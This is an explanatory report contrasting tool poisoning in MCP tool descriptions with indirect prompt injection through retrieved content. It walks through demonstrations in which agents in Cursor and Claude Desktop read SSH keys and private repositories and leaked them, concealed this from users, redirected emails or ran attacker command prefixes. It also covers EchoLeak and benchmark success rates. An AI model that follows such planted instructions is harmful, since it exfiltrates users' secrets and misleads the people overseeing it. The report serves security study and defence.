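# Tool Poisoning and Indirect Prompt Injection Through Retrieved Content: How the Two Attacks Differ

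## How an agent receives its instructions, tools and data

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. It can search the web, open a file or send an email, read the result, and choose the next step. Tool poisoning and indirect prompt injection through retrieved content both insert an outsider's instructions into the text the model works from, while the user makes only an ordinary request. In tool poisoning, the instructions are in a tool's definition, meaning the name, description and parameter schema from which the model learns what the tool is for. In retrieved-content injection, they are in a web page, email, document or bug report that the agent opens while working.

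Tool poisoning and indirect prompt injection are easy to confuse because both put hostile third-party text in front of a model that then misuses its tools. They differ in how that text reaches the model.

### The context, piece by piece

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each request must include all the text the model should work from. This text is called the context. A program called the host application runs the agent, assembles the context and executes the tool calls. The code editor Cursor and the chat program Claude Desktop are host applications.

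Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, a paper on tool poisoning, write the process down compactly. At the start of round t the context Cₜ holds the system prompt (standing orders from the application's developer), the user's request, the available tools with their descriptions and schemas, and the history of all earlier rounds, Hₜ₋₁ = {(a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)}. Each a is a tool call and each o is the text that the tool returned. The model generates a response from Cₜ, the host reads the next call aₜ out of that response and runs it, and the new pair joins the context:

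Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {(aₜ, oₜ)}

The history starts empty, but tool definitions are already in C₁, before the agent has called anything, and they stay in every later context. A web page that the agent fetches in round 4 first appears in C₅. Much of the difference between the two attacks follows from this timing. Some real hosts depart from this scheme by trimming old history or by using deferred tool loading, which adds a full definition to the context only when a search finds it or the agent needs it.

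Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the tool-use loop for its Claude models. The application first sends the tool definitions and the user's message, and the model responds with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool and sends a new request containing everything so far plus a user message with the result. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. When the application runs the tools, the model runs no code and never receives the implementation. It has the schema and any results returned so far, so for a tool it has not yet called, the definition is nearly all the evidence it has about what the tool does.

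According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the programming interface builds a special system prompt that contains, in order, a sentence about the available tools, formatting rules, the tool definitions and the developer's own system prompt. A tool description written by a third party is therefore in the same block as the developer's instructions, and comes before them. Tool results arrive later, inside a message with the same role as the user's. Microsoft describes a similar placement for OpenAI's models, with function descriptions in the system message and each result as a new message in the conversation.

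| Part of the context | Who writes it | When it first enters |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer of the host application | Before the first output |
| Tool definitions | Whoever publishes the tool, often a third party | Before the first output, unless the host defers loading |
| User message | The user | At the start of the task |
| Tool call | The model | In each round that uses a tool |
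| Tool result | The tool, which may pass on text by anyone at all | After the call |

The last row deserves a second look. An email tool can be perfectly honest and still return a message that a criminal wrote.

### The Model Context Protocol and its two messages

Developers can write their application's tools themselves, and at first they usually did. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, made it easy to add tools written by others. Under MCP, servers offer tools and data to host applications. Within about a year, one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

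The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles. The host is the AI application. It creates a separate client to communicate with each server it uses. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or over the internet. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the editor Visual Studio Code as a host, connected to a remote server for the error-tracking service Sentry and a local server for the file system. Security writers often use "client" for the whole host application, which can mislead. For example, the seven MCP clients that Huang and colleagues test are products that people use directly.

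In the Model Context Protocol, a client gets tool definitions and tool results from a server through two requests, tools/list and tools/call. The server answers tools/list with an array of tool definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, gives each definition a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the parameters and can also describe each one in words. A weather tool, for instance, has a sentence about current weather and a location parameter described as a city name or zip code. To use a tool, the client sends its name and arguments in tools/call, and the server returns a result, such as the temperature in New York. Poisoned definitions arrive in the reply to tools/list, while poisoned emails and web pages arrive in the reply to tools/call.

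Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. This isolation protects data from being read by a server, but it does much less to stop a server from influencing the agent, because the host usually combines the tools of all its servers into one registry for the model. For example, a weather server cannot read an email server's data, but its tool description may sit a few lines above the email server's in the same context. The protocol leaves it to each application to decide how to manage that context.

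Writers on MCP security often say that tool definitions arrive when a server connects or, as in *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), during a "registration phase". This matched the protocol at the time. The March 2025 version was a "stateful session protocol" (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2025), in which the client and server opened a session and kept it. The release of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now stands alone, and a client may keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example). Definitions therefore arrive whenever the host fetches the list, which need not happen only once, at connection. The order of events is the same, because the model needs a definition to choose a tool, and a result exists only after a call.

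### Why instructions and data run together

A language model receives the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's message and any fetched web page as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it computes the next token from the whole sequence. Markers show where one part ends and another begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. But this is a learned tendency, and no mechanism inside the model prevents a sentence in a web page from having the same effect as one in the system prompt. A program that queries a database, by contrast, can send the command and the user's data separately, so that nothing typed into a web form runs as a command.

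The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (April 2025) that models will act on any text that is convincing enough. He also argued that this weakness exists wherever a model has tools and may encounter untrusted input, with or without MCP. This seems right, and it explains why the two attacks belong to one family even though they are delivered so differently.

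Stricter labelling would help only partly, because tool descriptions and tool results both carry guidance that the model is supposed to follow. Anthropic advises developers to explain in a tool's description what the tool does, when the model should use it and how it behaves. The MCP specification suggests that a server which stores shopping baskets should state their expiry time in a tool's description, so that the model can take it into account. In another of the specification's examples, a booking tool returns an error saying that the departure date must be in the future, together with today's date. Host applications should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. A rule that the model must never act on anything in a tool result would prevent such corrections and most other useful work.

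Instructions are normal in a tool description but less expected in retrieved content, so a model or filter can treat an order in a restaurant review as odd. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) call names, descriptions and schemas "pre-execution artifacts" and observe that MCP puts natural-language text directly in the control loop, whereas conventional software interfaces rely on fixed definitions that a machine can check.

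### Where the two names come from

Prompt injection, or overriding a model's instructions with one's own text, was a known problem by 2022, when the attacker was typically the user. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described a version in which the attacker doesn't interact with the application directly. They argued that software built on language models blurs the line between data and instructions, so an outsider can attack it by planting text in material it is likely to retrieve. They tried this on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and called it indirect prompt injection. The term covers any instructions that reach a model through third-party text rather than the user's message.

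Invariant Labs, an agent security company, named tool poisoning on 1 April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification*, written by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer. The company had built a server with a tool that adds two numbers. Besides describing the arithmetic, the tool's description included instructions to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents along in an extra parameter. When Invariant Labs connected the server to Cursor, the agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full input. Invariant Labs defined the attack as malicious instructions in MCP tool descriptions that are visible to models but not to users, and traced it to an assumption in MCP's security model that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

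That assumption still held more than a year later. The July 2026 specification includes checking tool results before they reach the model in its list of precautions for clients, but the list has no matching item for tool descriptions. The omission is more noticeable because, under the same specification, clients should distrust a tool's annotations (optional properties that describe its behaviour) unless they come from a trusted server. Huang and colleagues also criticise the protocol for letting clients pass a server's metadata into the context without validating it. They place the exploitation in the model's reasoning on the client side, although the tool itself runs on the server.

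Willison's article, which appeared eight days after the notice, compares the two attacks on an assistant with access to a user's WhatsApp messages. In the first scenario, which he takes from Invariant Labs, the user has also installed a malicious server, and the definition of one of its tools redirects outgoing messages to the attacker. In the second, which involves no malicious server, somebody sends the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the assistant reads it along with the others. Both attacks could do much the same damage.

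### How authors classify them

Most authors classify tool poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection. Invariant Labs called it a specialised form in the notice that named the attack, and Huang and colleagues call it a specific form. Their reasoning is that a tool description written by an outside publisher is third-party text, and the category covers all third-party text.

Li and colleagues call tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection and, in the same short passage, "a separate and more challenging threat class". They base the second label on an earlier finding that payloads written for retrieved content succeed far less often when researchers move them into tool descriptions. The two labels are compatible, since a subclass may well need its own methods of study. But the finding covers only reused payloads, so on its own it does not show how dangerous a payload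 is when it is written for a tool description.

Zhou and colleagues also treat tool poisoning as a type of indirect prompt injection, but they define it by its effect, which is to manipulate the agent's choice of tool. They count payloads in returned content as well as in tool descriptions, so a web page that gets an agent to call a particular tool is tool poisoning under their definition. Huang and colleagues would not count it, because they require the instructions to be in tool metadata. Anyone comparing success rates from papers on "tool poisoning" therefore has to check which attack each paper tested.

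Practitioners' lists group the attacks in other ways. OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software security risks, puts prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. Huang and colleagues write at one point that tool poisoning ranks first, but the entry covers prompt injection in general. The edition they use, since superseded, had a separate seventh entry for insecure plugins, which could arguably cover poisoned tools too. They also cite a list by the Model Context Protocol Security Working Group that includes connection to a malicious server, the event that makes tool poisoning possible. Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort attacks by the component that should stop them, in six layers that run from the model's provider to the registries that distribute servers. This scheme may be the most useful one for people building defences, though it does not settle what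 each attack should be called.

From here on, tool poisoning means malicious instructions in any field of a tool definition, whether or not the user can see that field. Retrieved-content injection means malicious instructions in a page, email, file or record that the agent reads during a task. Both are forms of indirect prompt injection. A hostile server that publishes a tool with a clean definition but hides instructions in what the tool returns is harder to classify. The server's owner has the same control as a tool poisoner, but the text reaches the model as a tool result, and only after a call. This report groups this case with other tool results because it compares the attacks first by when the text enters the context.

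## The two attacks step by step

In April and May 2025, Invariant Labs published two demonstrations of attacks that extract private data through an agent with access to it. In the first, the attacker's instructions are in the definition of the addition tool from the company's first notice. In the second, they are in a bug report on a public website, and none of the agent's tools is malicious. Invariant Labs staged both attacks itself, and it sells security software for agents. The demonstrations show how each attack can work, but not how often it would succeed.

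### The addition tool in Cursor

The first step is to add the malicious server to Cursor. According to Beurer-Kellner's personal website, the experiment used a small server on the researcher's own machine, with a single tool for adding numbers. Cursor fetched the tool's definition, which listed two numbers and a written note as parameters, although addition does not need a note. The hidden instructions told the model that, before using the tool, it should read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) and copy both into the note. The pretext was that the tool would not work otherwise. The instructions also told the model to talk about the mathematics of addition in the meantime and not to mention the files.

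At this stage the user could see that the tool existed, but Cursor did not display its description, so even a careful user could not have read it.

The user then asked for a simple sum. The first context, C₁, held Cursor's system prompt, the tool definitions and this request, so it included the attacker's text before the model had produced any output. The text was there because the user had added the server and Cursor supplied the tool's definition, and it would have been there for any other request. The sum mattered only because it gave the model a reason to use the tool.

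Next the agent read the files, which it could do without the malicious server because Cursor's agent can open files on the user's computer. This put the private data in the agent's context alongside the attacker's instructions, but the attacker still had none of it. According to Beurer-Kellner, the agent explained its behaviour as "adding context for personalization".

In its call to the addition tool, the model filled in the two numbers and put the contents of the files in the note. According to Invariant Labs, Cursor's confirmation dialog showed only a simple summary with the tool's name, and the SSH key did not appear even in the extended view. Once the user approved what looked like a sum, Cursor sent the call, files included, to the server. The theft is hard to notice because the user had asked for this call.

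The tool's code only added the two numbers, so the server's reply was correct and harmless. A filter that inspected only that reply would have found nothing wrong. Beurer-Kellner stresses that the attack involved no injected code, since the model wrote some text and the client passed it on.

The published accounts differ on which SSH key the attack targets. In the code on Beurer-Kellner's website, it is the public key, which people share freely, but his prose and the company's notice both refer to the private key. The difference probably matters less than it seems, because both versions also target the configuration file, which typically holds the credentials for the user's other MCP servers.

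A more serious limitation is that the server ran locally, so it could probably have read the same files itself, without any model. The method is more useful to the operator of a remote server, who can reach the user's files only through the agent.

### The public issue on GitHub

GitHub hosts programming projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue". Through GitHub's official MCP server, an agent can read issues and files and propose changes, known as pull requests, with whatever access the user has given it.

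Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, describes an account with one public repository, a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The attacker opened an issue on the game that looks like a suggestion from an admirer. In the text, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the attacker praises the project and complains that its author deserves more recognition. The attacker then asks the reader to go through the introductory file, or README, of all the author's repositories, add a section about the author to the game's README, and list the author's other projects there, adding that the author does not care about privacy. The issue never mentions private repositories, but "all" includes them when the reader is an agent with the owner's access.

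At this point the issue was only a public web page, and no model had it in its context. The attacker had to wait for the owner or their agent to look at it.

The owner was using Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and asked it to look at the repository's open issues. C₁ contained the system prompt, the GitHub server's legitimate tool definitions and this request, none of which included hostile text. If the owner had asked about something unrelated to the issues, the agent would have had no reason to fetch the attacker's text.

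The agent then used the GitHub server to go through the issues until it came to the malicious one. The attacker's text entered the context at this step, in the result of a tool call that the model made because the user had asked for the issues. The issue was public, so the user could have read it on GitHub beforehand, but people ask an agent to look through their issues partly to avoid reading them all.

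The agent followed the instructions and read from the private repositories. The GitHub server correctly returned the requested data, which entered the agent's context but had not yet leaked.

The agent leaked the owner's data by opening a pull request on the public repository, where anybody, including the attacker, could read it. The pull request contained information about the owner's private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. In Cursor, the stolen files went to the attacker's server in the input of a tool call. The GitHub attacker had no server, so needed a public place where the agent could write.

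Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, so the owner had chances to stop the leak. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching. *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, on the news site DevClass, reports that careful checking would avoid the leak, but only if the user checks every detail each time, which becomes burdensome when an agent makes many calls.

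Even so, the owner was better placed than the Cursor user. An attentive owner could have asked why a request to look at issues required reading private projects or writing to a public one. The Cursor user expected the final call, and the dialog hid the only suspicious thing about it. Part of this difference comes from the host applications and could change with a redesign. If Cursor had shown full descriptions and inputs, the addition tool would have looked very odd.

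Invariant Labs says that this attack, unlike tool poisoning, works with fully trusted tools. It calls the problem architectural and says GitHub alone cannot solve it by patching the server. This is right about the general problem, but a server can limit whose text reaches the agent through it. DevClass mentions a proposal for an optional filter that would pass on issues and comments only from people who already have permission to change the repository. The filter would have blocked this attack, but it would also block many useful reports from people without that permission.

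### One call apart

In their simplest form, the two routes look like this, where a₁ is the agent's first tool call, a₂ its second, and so on:

- **Poisoned definition.** C₁ already contains the attacker's text. Call a₁ reads the private file, and a₂ sends it to the attacker's tool.
- **Malicious issue.** C₁ is clean. Call a₁ fetches the issue, a₂ reads the private file, and a₃ publishes it.

Real runs take more calls than this, since the agent may read several files or issues. In both attacks, though, the attacker's text enters the agent's context first, then the secret, and then a tool call sends the secret out. With a poisoned tool definition, the attacker's text is already in the context before the agent acts.

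This affects how much of the agent's behaviour the attacker can influence. In the GitHub case, the model first decided to fetch the issues based only on the user's request and benign text. If the agent had written a plan at that point, the plan would have been sound, and a later departure from it would have been a warning sign. In the Cursor case, the model read the attacker's text along with the request, so any plan it made could already have included reading the files.

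In both attacks, the secret reaches the model as a result from a legitimate tool. Cursor's file reader and the GitHub server both worked as intended. The attacks differ in where the attacker's instructions are when the model produces its next call.

### Where each text lands in the context

Beurer-Kellner writes that most host applications join all tool descriptions into a single prompt, which the model treats as part of its system context. Current documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI agrees with this. Anthropic puts tool definitions into a system prompt, ahead of the developer's instructions. OpenAI's function calling guide says that functions go into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training. Definitions therefore count against the context limit, and OpenAI charges for them as input.

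OpenAI gives a more detailed prompt layout for gpt-oss, its family of open models. Every message has one of five roles. The system message holds basic facts, such as the date, and any built-in tools. The developer message holds the developer's instructions, which most people call the system prompt, followed by the definitions of all other tools. The user's message comes next. When instructions conflict, the model ranks them by role in the order system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output), tool. A poisoned tool definition therefore ranks with the developer's instructions, above the user's, while an issue that a tool returns ranks lowest.

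That ranking probably overstates the protection against retrieved content. It settles conflicts between instructions, and neither attack openly contradicts the user. The owner of the Pac-Man game asked the agent to look at the issues, and the malicious issue contained instructions to do more. The Cursor user asked for a sum, and the agent returned it. In both cases the attacker's instructions added a task to the user's request, so a model could follow both without deciding which outranks the other.

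Tool results go in a place of their own, after the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Claude's tool output goes in a specially marked block, which must come before any ordinary text in the user-role message, or the API rejects the request. OpenAI's function-calling guide has the application return a separate output item with an identifier that ties it to the call or, in an older interface, a message with the role "tool". In gpt-oss, the output is a separate message whose role is the name of the tool. All of these designs let the model distinguish tool output from the user's words.

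The separate slot is useful because providers can train models to be wary of it. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put untrusted content only in tool results, never in the system prompt or plain user text, because Claude is trained to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. It also warns them not to put their own instructions in tool results, since Claude may ignore them or flag them as an attack.

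Even when its publisher is unknown, a poisoned tool definition is in the system prompt, which Anthropic tells developers to keep free of untrusted text. Anthropic's list of third-party content includes web pages, emails, documents and tool results, but not tool definitions. Anthropic also recommends using a tool's description to explain where the tool's results come from, for example an email from an unknown sender, so that Claude can judge how far to trust them. This is sensible when the developer writes the description, but it gives whoever writes the description some influence over how the model reads the tool's results.

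A developer can build an application that finds relevant documents and pastes them into the user's message, or even the system prompt, instead of returning them as tool output. Anthropic warns against this. An instruction in a document could then reach the model without being marked as content to treat with scepticism.

A privileged position also does not guarantee that an attack succeeds, as the weak results of payloads moved into tool descriptions suggest. The position determines how the model is likely to weigh a text, but success also depends on the wording and how well it fits the task.

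### When definitions arrive late

With deferred tool loading, definitions don't always come first. Developers use it mostly to save tokens. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a typical setup with five servers can use about 55,000 tokens on definitions before Claude does any work, and Claude gets worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50.

With tool search, the context starts with a search tool and any tools the developer chose to load immediately. When Claude needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and parameters of the remaining ones. The interface returns up to five matches by default and expands them into full definitions in the conversation, where they stay available in later turns. The deferred definitions never enter the system prompt. OpenAI does much the same for GPT-5.4 and later models, adding newly found tools at the end of the context.

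GitHub already uses this arrangement in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, which turns tool search on by default if the model supports it and the user has connected enough tools to make it worthwhile. With other models, Copilot CLI loads all the tools at the start. Users can also keep a particular server's tools permanently loaded.

If Cursor had deferred the addition tool, C₁ would not have contained the attacker's text. The user would have asked for a sum, and the model might have searched for a tool that adds numbers. The poisoned definition would then have entered C₂ as a search result. The attack could have continued as before, with one call to read the files and another to send them, for a total of three calls, the same number as in the simplest GitHub case. The attacker's text would have arrived after the user's request and because of it.

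Deferral would therefore have delayed this attack without preventing it, since the user wanted a tool that adds. Deferral makes a bigger difference for requests unrelated to the poisoned tool, because a search is less likely to bring up its definition. How much authority a model gives to a definition that appears mid-conversation is unclear. The text no longer has the authority of the system prompt, but it still arrives as a tool definition, which the model must follow to use the tool.

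### The two routes side by side

The table describes the two demonstrations as they ran, and notes where deferred loading would change the first.

| | Tool poisoning: the addition tool | Retrieved-content injection: the GitHub issue |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of entry | Before the model's first output; with deferred loading, after a search finds the tool | During the task, when the agent fetches the issue |
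| Trigger | The user adds the server and the host supplies its definitions | The user asks about open issues and the model calls an honest tool to read them |
| Place in the context | With the system or developer material, ahead of the user's message; with deferred loading, inside the conversation | In the slot for tool output, after the user's message |
| Visibility to the user | Cursor showed neither the description nor the full input of the call | The issue was on a public page, and Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each call unless the user had switched this off |
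| Step at which harm occurs | The call to the attacker's tool, with the files in an extra parameter | The call to GitHub's own tool that opens a public pull request |

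## How a tool can influence an agent without being called

In the attack on Cursor, the attacker's addition tool influenced the agent before it was called, because its description led the agent to open the files the attacker wanted. The agent still had to call the tool, because that call carried the stolen files. If another tool can do the damage, the attacker doesn't need that call, and the poisoned tool can influence an agent that never calls it. This is the zero-invocation property. A malicious email, by contrast, can't influence the agent until something fetches it.

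### Every loaded definition counts

The property follows from how a model picks its next call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, a paper on detecting poisoned tools, write the choice as a function. Slightly simplified, it is:

(T, A) = F(Q, D)

To choose a tool and fill in its arguments, the model processes the user's request together with all loaded tool definitions, honest and malicious. These include the definitions of tools it does not call, because it can reject a tool only after processing its description. The model processes the whole set again at every step, and once more when it writes its final reply to the user. A sentence in an unused tool's description can therefore affect which tool the model calls, the arguments it fills in, and its final reply.

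Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns of attack in which the agent never calls the malicious tool. In the first, the agent calls the wrong tool for the user's request, as when the user asks for a new folder and the agent reads an SSH key. In the second, the agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. For example, it correctly picks the email tool but sends the message to the wrong address.

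Wang and colleagues also looked for this influence inside models, using attention scores, which roughly indicate how strongly each earlier part of the context contributes to the next token. In normal calls, the user's request and the definition of the called tool had high scores. In poisoned calls, the user's request had low scores, and a tool that the model did not call had high ones. This fits the idea that the uncalled tool's text was driving the call, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that the causal meaning of attention is still in dispute.

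An addition tool's description can govern how a model uses an email tool. Honest descriptions refer to other tools too. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers, and at least six of the descriptions named a sibling tool, for example to recommend it as a replacement. Models need such advice to choose well among similar tools. Shaikh and Montaruli also point out that a description is free text, with no limits on its content and no machine-readable security information. Descriptions also have no marker to show that a sentence applies only to the tool it belongs to.

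### Line jumping

The security company Trail of Bits called the property "line jumping", because the attacker's text gets in ahead of the security checks. Its *Jumping the line* (April 2025) presents a tool that supposedly retrieves a description of the user's computer. The tool's own description falsely claims that the computer runs an obscure operating system, nearly identical to Linux, on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is really a command that lets every account on the machine read and change the user's home folder. The description gives an innocent meaning for each part of the prefix, cites compliance rules, and asks the model not to mention any of this to the user.

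The description ends with two lists of example questions. The model must call the tool for questions in the first list, such as which package a Python programmer could use to open a certain kind of network connection. It should apply the instructions without calling the tool for questions in the second list, such as how much disk space the user has or what the machine's IP address is.

An agent answers the questions in the second list by running a command with some other tool. Suppose the user asks about disk space. C₁ already contains the poisoned definition, and the agent's first call, a₁, sends a legitimate command-running tool the attacker's prefix followed by a valid command. The result, o₁, is the correct answer to the user's question. The attack is complete after one call, whereas the simplest version of the GitHub attack needed three. The malicious server only supplied its list of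 tools.

Trail of Bits reports that the applications and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other MCP tools. The article gives no number of trials, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The harm in this example is fairly modest, because opening a folder to other accounts on the same computer helps only an attacker who already has some access to that computer. The more important finding is that text from one tool ended up inside a command that a different tool ran.

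### Redirecting a trusted email tool

Invariant Labs had shown the same thing with email a little earlier. In the second experiment of its April 2025 notice, Cursor was connected to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with another bogus addition tool. The addition tool's description claimed that it had a side effect on the email tool, and that while the addition tool was available, all emails had to go to one particular address, which belonged to the attacker. The pretext was a technical problem with mail delivery. According to the description, the system would find the real recipient in the body of the message, and the application would crash if the agent filled in the recipient field normally. The description contained no instruction to read a file or pass on a secret.

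The user then asked the agent to email a named recipient, but the agent sent the email to the attacker. In the notation above, T = T′ and A ≠ A′, since the agent used the right tool with the wrong address.

The pretext about delivery matters here because the user had named a recipient, so the attacker's instruction conflicted with the request more openly than in the first experiment. An agent that believed the pretext could put the attacker's address in the field and still think it was doing what the user wanted. One weakness of the attack is that the real recipient gets nothing and may eventually ask where the message is.

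Invariant Labs uses the term shadowing for cases where one tool's definition changes how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. It concluded that shadowing is enough to hijack an agent's behaviour towards trusted servers, so the attack can work without the agent calling the malicious tool. Beretta, Carlock and Pease give a financial example in *MCP Tools*, an article from the software company Elastic. A tool that returns a daily inspirational quote has hidden instructions in its description to add a 0.5% fee to every outgoing payment and send the fee to the attacker's account. Even if the user never asks for a quote, the agent reads the description whenever it uses the payment tool. This is an illustration, and the article reports no test of it on a real payment system.

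Shadowing and the zero-invocation property often occur together, but each can occur without the other. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, also counts it as shadowing when a malicious server puts instructions in a tool's response that later change how the agent uses other servers' tools. This attack requires the agent to call the malicious tool first. Conversely, a poisoned definition can make an agent write a misleading reply without changing its use of any tool, which is zero-invocation without shadowing.

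Terminology varies considerably between papers. Li and colleagues use "implicit tool poisoning" for attacks in which the poisoned tool is never called. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) uses the same phrase for a description that biases the agent towards the attacker's tool over its competitors, so the attacker wants the tool to be called. In *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) use "tool shadowing" for a server that registers tools to overshadow legitimate ones. Their attack of that name had a mean success rate of only 0.7%, but this has no bearing on Invariant Labs' email experiment.

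### Measuring attacks in which the poisoned tool stays idle

Unlike these demonstrations, *MCP-ITP* (Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports a success rate, measured on 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built on real MCP servers. Each case involves three tools. The first is the one the agent would normally use for the user's request. The second is a legitimate but more powerful tool on the same honest server, which the attacker wants the agent to misuse. The third is the attacker's own, and its description is meant to divert the agent from the first tool to the second. In the paper's example, the user asks to read a file, and the agent instead uses the legitimate file-writing tool to modify the user's SSH key.

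Li and colleagues compared the hand-written tool descriptions from MCPTox with ones written by an automated system that revised its own drafts. A run succeeded only if the agent called the powerful legitimate tool, and failed if it called the attacker's tool directly. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), which gives the "12 LLM agents" in their abstract. The table shows most of the results as percentages of valid responses.

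| Model | Success, hand-written | Success, automated | Agent called the poisoned tool itself, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 8.7 |
| o1-mini | 59.5 | 82.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2 | 84.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0 | 47.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning | 45.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32b, no reasoning | 9.5 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235b, no reasoning | 8.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 |
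| Qwen3-8b, reasoning | 20.3 | 40.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8b, no reasoning | 4.3 | 7.4 | 24.9 |

The hand-written descriptions succeeded in 4.3% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model. The best automated result was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5-turbo. Automation helped a lot on some models but hardly at all on DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A low success rate does not always mean that the model resisted the attack. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235b misused the legitimate tool in only 16.5% of the automated cases, but it called the poisoned tool itself in another 53.7% and ignored the poisoned description in just 29.8%. Li and colleagues' definition of success is the right one for isolating the zero-invocation property, but the resulting rate understates how often the attacker's text had some effect.

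Reasoning made the Qwen3 models much more vulnerable. Li and colleagues relate this to capability, since the more capable models in their test were generally easier to divert. A more specific possibility is that a model that works through the steps of a task before acting is more likely to include the powerful tool, because the poisoned descriptions present it as a required preliminary step. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

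Li and colleagues ran each setting only once. Shaikh and Montaruli object more generally that benchmarks of this type record whether the model produced the attacker's call but do not check whether the call ran and caused harm. The nine models are also old. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and none is newer than 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use now.

### Tests on 2026 models

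Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in July 2026, using 12 frameworks for building agents. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server. Across 45 scenarios, the attacks succeeded in 22.9% of completed runs. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

The most successful descriptions in this study referred to a legitimate tool by name, much as in the zero-invocation design. But in 1,067 of the 2,113 successes, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the attacker's own tools. The poisoned tool could therefore have gone uncalled in at most 1,046 successes, or about 11% of all completed runs. In 742 of these, a request reached the web server that stood in for the attacker's. Only the legitimate server's tools could send such a request, so a legitimate tool must have sent it,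 although Shaikh and Montaruli do not report whether the agent had also called a malicious tool. Their shadowing attack succeeded in 29 of 208 runs (13.9%).

*COPEX* includes two attacks that come close to addressing the same question. The first uses poisoned descriptions to induce calls that the task does not need, and it succeeded in 40% of runs with Claude Opus 4.7, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80% with GPT-5.5. The second uses descriptions to redirect or change the user's parameters, and it succeeded in 0% of runs with Opus 4.7, 66.7% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1. Each rate comes from only 15 runs. In a separate set of five undefended runs, GPT-5.5's rate for the second attack was 20%, so individual rates are not very stable. Birhan and colleagues do not report whether the agent called the poisoned tool either.

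The property therefore probably persists in many 2026 models, since some of them still let a tool's description direct how they use legitimate tools. It is unclear how often this happens when the agent never calls the attacker's tool. The best models seem to have become much harder to influence this way, but Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training.

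### Zero-invocation and zero-click

"Zero-invocation" resembles "zero-click", security researchers' term for attacks that do not require the victim to click on anything. The best-known zero-click attack on an AI assistant is EchoLeak, a retrieved-content injection. Aim Security discovered it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's work emails and files.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that look like normal business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. It follows the instructions and puts confidential information in the address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer automatically tries to load the image, and this request sends the information to the attacker. Aim Security had to get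 past several of Microsoft's safeguards to make this work.

The attack counts as zero-click because the employee never has to open the email or click a link. But Reddy and Gujral's threat model assumes that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. If the employee never asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, the attacker's text would have no effect.

Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the problem in May and disclosed it in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used it. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail inbox.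 Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. Here too, the agent had to read the email first.

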